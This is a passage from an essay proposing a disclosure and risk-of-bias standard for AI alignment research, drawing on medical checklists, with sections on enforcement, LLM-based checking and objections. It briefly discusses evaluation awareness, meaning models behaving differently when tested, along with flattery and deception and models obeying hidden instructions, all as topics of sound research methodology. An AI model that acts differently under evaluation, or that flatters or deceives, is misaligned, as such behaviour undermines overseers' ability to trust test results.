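An organisation that adopts the standard should require authors to disclose what they did, but should not insist on a good rating. The o3 result from OpenAI and Apollo Research was rated at high risk of bias mainly because they looked for evaluation awareness and published what they found. If a conference rejected every result rated at high risk, the next team would have a reason not to look for evaluation awareness.

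The first company to publish its refusal rates and failed runs may look worse than competitors that publish neither. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, in which everyone might benefit from a stricter norm but nobody gains by adopting it alone. An outside body that applied the same rule to every company would remove most of the disadvantage.

Conferences can enforce the standard for the papers they receive by withholding acceptance until authors answer its questions. Medical journals had their best result when someone compared the manuscript with the checklist at that stage. At the pace of the checker at *BMJ Open*, the draft's 17 questions would take about three hours per paper. A conference with 500 alignment papers would therefore need about 1,500 hours, or 150 if it checked a random tenth. Conference checks would also miss results that companies publish only on their own websites.

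Funders can act earlier, by requiring grant applications to state the number of training runs and the choice of comparison model. They can also pay for the retests, which conferences can't. But they have no influence over companies that finance their own research, and those companies train many of the models people worry about most.

A laboratory could require the disclosures in its own reports immediately, and only its staff know how many versions of a model they trained before choosing one. But it also has the strongest interest in making its work look good, so an internal rule would be more convincing if outsiders could inspect the training records.

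Outside auditors could do that inspection, and could confirm facts that a company doesn't want to publish. But it matters who chooses and pays the auditors, and few of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclosed this. An auditor would also need the right to see discarded runs as well as the finished model.

Regulators and standards bodies have moved in this direction during 2026, though mainly through voluntary advice. Neither NIST's January draft nor the international measurement network's July guidance requires a team to train a fair comparison model. An official interpretation of the EU code's rule on internal validity could require developers who credit an improvement to a method to test a copy of the model trained without that method.

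Navaie has mapped ECAISA's principles to NIST's risk-management framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code, and noted what ECAISA adds to each. A similar map for the six domains would show a company that already follows one of these documents which extra facts it has to record.

The first adopter should test the requirement as medical journals tested theirs. A conference could check a randomly chosen half of its alignment papers, then compare how many of the 17 questions the published versions answer between the two halves. It could later retest a sample from each half to find out whether the checked papers made more accurate claims.

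### Could language models do the checking?

A language model could read 500 papers in an afternoon, but evidence from medicine suggests that it would miss many reporting gaps. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on the text of 150 trial reports, using a list of 37 CONSORT items. Two trained people had independently classified every item in each report as adequately reported, inadequately reported or not applicable, and a third had settled their disagreements.

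Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best models, was right 80.6% of the time. That figure overstates its ability, because the authors had adequately reported 69.7% of the items, and a program that approved everything would have been right that often. Kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.28 for the two best models and slightly negative for the two worst.

A journal mainly wants to know which items are missing, and here the models did badly. He and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of missing items that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct:

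F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 mini had the highest F1 for missing items, at 0.385. F1 combines recall, the share of missing items caught, with precision, the share of warnings that are correct. If the model's precision and recall were equal, it caught about 326 of the 847 missing items, and about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. F1 for adequately reported items reached 0.887.

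If a paper did not mention any changes to the trial's methods, models often classed the item as "not applicable" instead of unreported. They also often accepted a description of the random sequence as evidence of allocation concealment. In an alignment paper, a model could similarly mistake a statement that the judge was independent for evidence that it was blind.

The instructions may have made the results worse. He and colleagues asked the models to list only the items that were missing or not applicable, and counted everything else as adequately reported, including any item a model overlooked. The published figures are also not quite consistent. With 80.6% accuracy and this mix of items, kappa across the whole set should be at least 0.36, so the researchers may have averaged it in some other way. Neither problem explains away the poor detection of missing items, but a better procedure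 could well improve it.

All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and He and colleagues gave them no worked examples, figures or tables. Newer models may do much better. Before relying on one, a conference should test it on alignment papers that people have already checked, and measure how many omissions it catches rather than its overall accuracy.

Srinivasan and colleagues' model mostly made the opposite mistake, overlooking information that authors had reported. A conference could guard against both mistakes by having the model quote the passage that answers each question. A simple program could confirm that each quotation is in the paper. A person would then check whether the quotations answer the questions, and ask the authors about any question for which the model found no quotation. This would take much less than three hours per paper, and if the model had missed a passage, an author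 could quickly point to the right page.

### Objections

Critics of checklists will say that authors learn to fill them in without changing anything, and the medical experiments support this. Questions that authors can answer with "yes" encourage the habit. Questions that require a number are harder to answer with an empty phrase, and someone with the training records can check an answer such as "We trained three models of each kind, and the rates ranged from 6% to 20%." An author could still lie, but would have to invent figures rather than choose a vague word. Random audits, like those in ECAISA's anti-gaming measures, would give authors a reason to be accurate.

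Small teams have a stronger complaint. Training five models of each kind costs five times as much as training one, and a doctoral student may have the budget for only two runs. Disclosure alone takes little effort, since such a team can report that it trained one model of each kind and limit its claim to those two models. Under tiers like Navaie's, a student with an exploratory idea would also need to provide much less evidence than a company that relies on a method to release a powerful model. The student's result would still get a worse rating than the company's, but cheap access to computing would do more to reduce that disadvantage than a lenient tool would.

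Safeguards can also make it harder for a study to answer its question. In *Fool's gold*, Anand, Norrie and colleagues (2020) argue that blinding can make trials needlessly complex or produce results that no longer address the clinical question. Alignment researchers could run into the same problem if they rewrite every answer in a neutral style so that the judge can't recognise the model, because the rewriting may remove the flattery they set out to measure. An appraiser should accept a good reason for leaving out a safeguard but still record the risk.

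Others may fear that a standard would lock in today's methods. CONSORT went 15 years between its last two versions, and alignment methods change much faster. A list that names particular tests would soon be out of date, and a "low risk" rating based on a test that newer models recognise would be worse than no rating. The draft partly avoids this problem by including a question about whether a model behaved as it would outside a test, without specifying how to find out. Its maintainers could also number the versions, review the standard every year, and drop questions that prove unrelated to exaggerated results.

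Medical evidence gives this objection some support. *Empirical Evidence of Associations Between Trial Quality and Effect Size* reports that only allocation concealment was linked with slightly smaller effects in all three sets of trials it compared. In one set, the trials that met several other quality criteria reported larger effects. Appraisal questions that work for papers on training against deception might likewise fail for papers on methods that stop a model obeying hidden instructions. For now, it would be sensible to require the disclosures widely but treat the ratings as provisional until someone has tested them in more than one area.

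The last objection is that companies may refuse to publish training data, test tasks or attack methods. They sometimes have good reasons, since published tests can end up in the next model's training data and some attacks are dangerous. But most of the details missing from the two results appraised earlier, such as the number of training runs, the refusal rates and the judge's error rates, would give nothing dangerous away. If the amount of training is a commercial secret, a company can still state that both models had the same amount.

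An outside body could inspect material that has to stay private and publish a signed statement, as STREAM allows for chemical and biological tests. Readers then have to trust that body, so it should say who paid it and what it was allowed to see. If a company also refuses outside inspection, an appraiser can only rate the domain "unclear".
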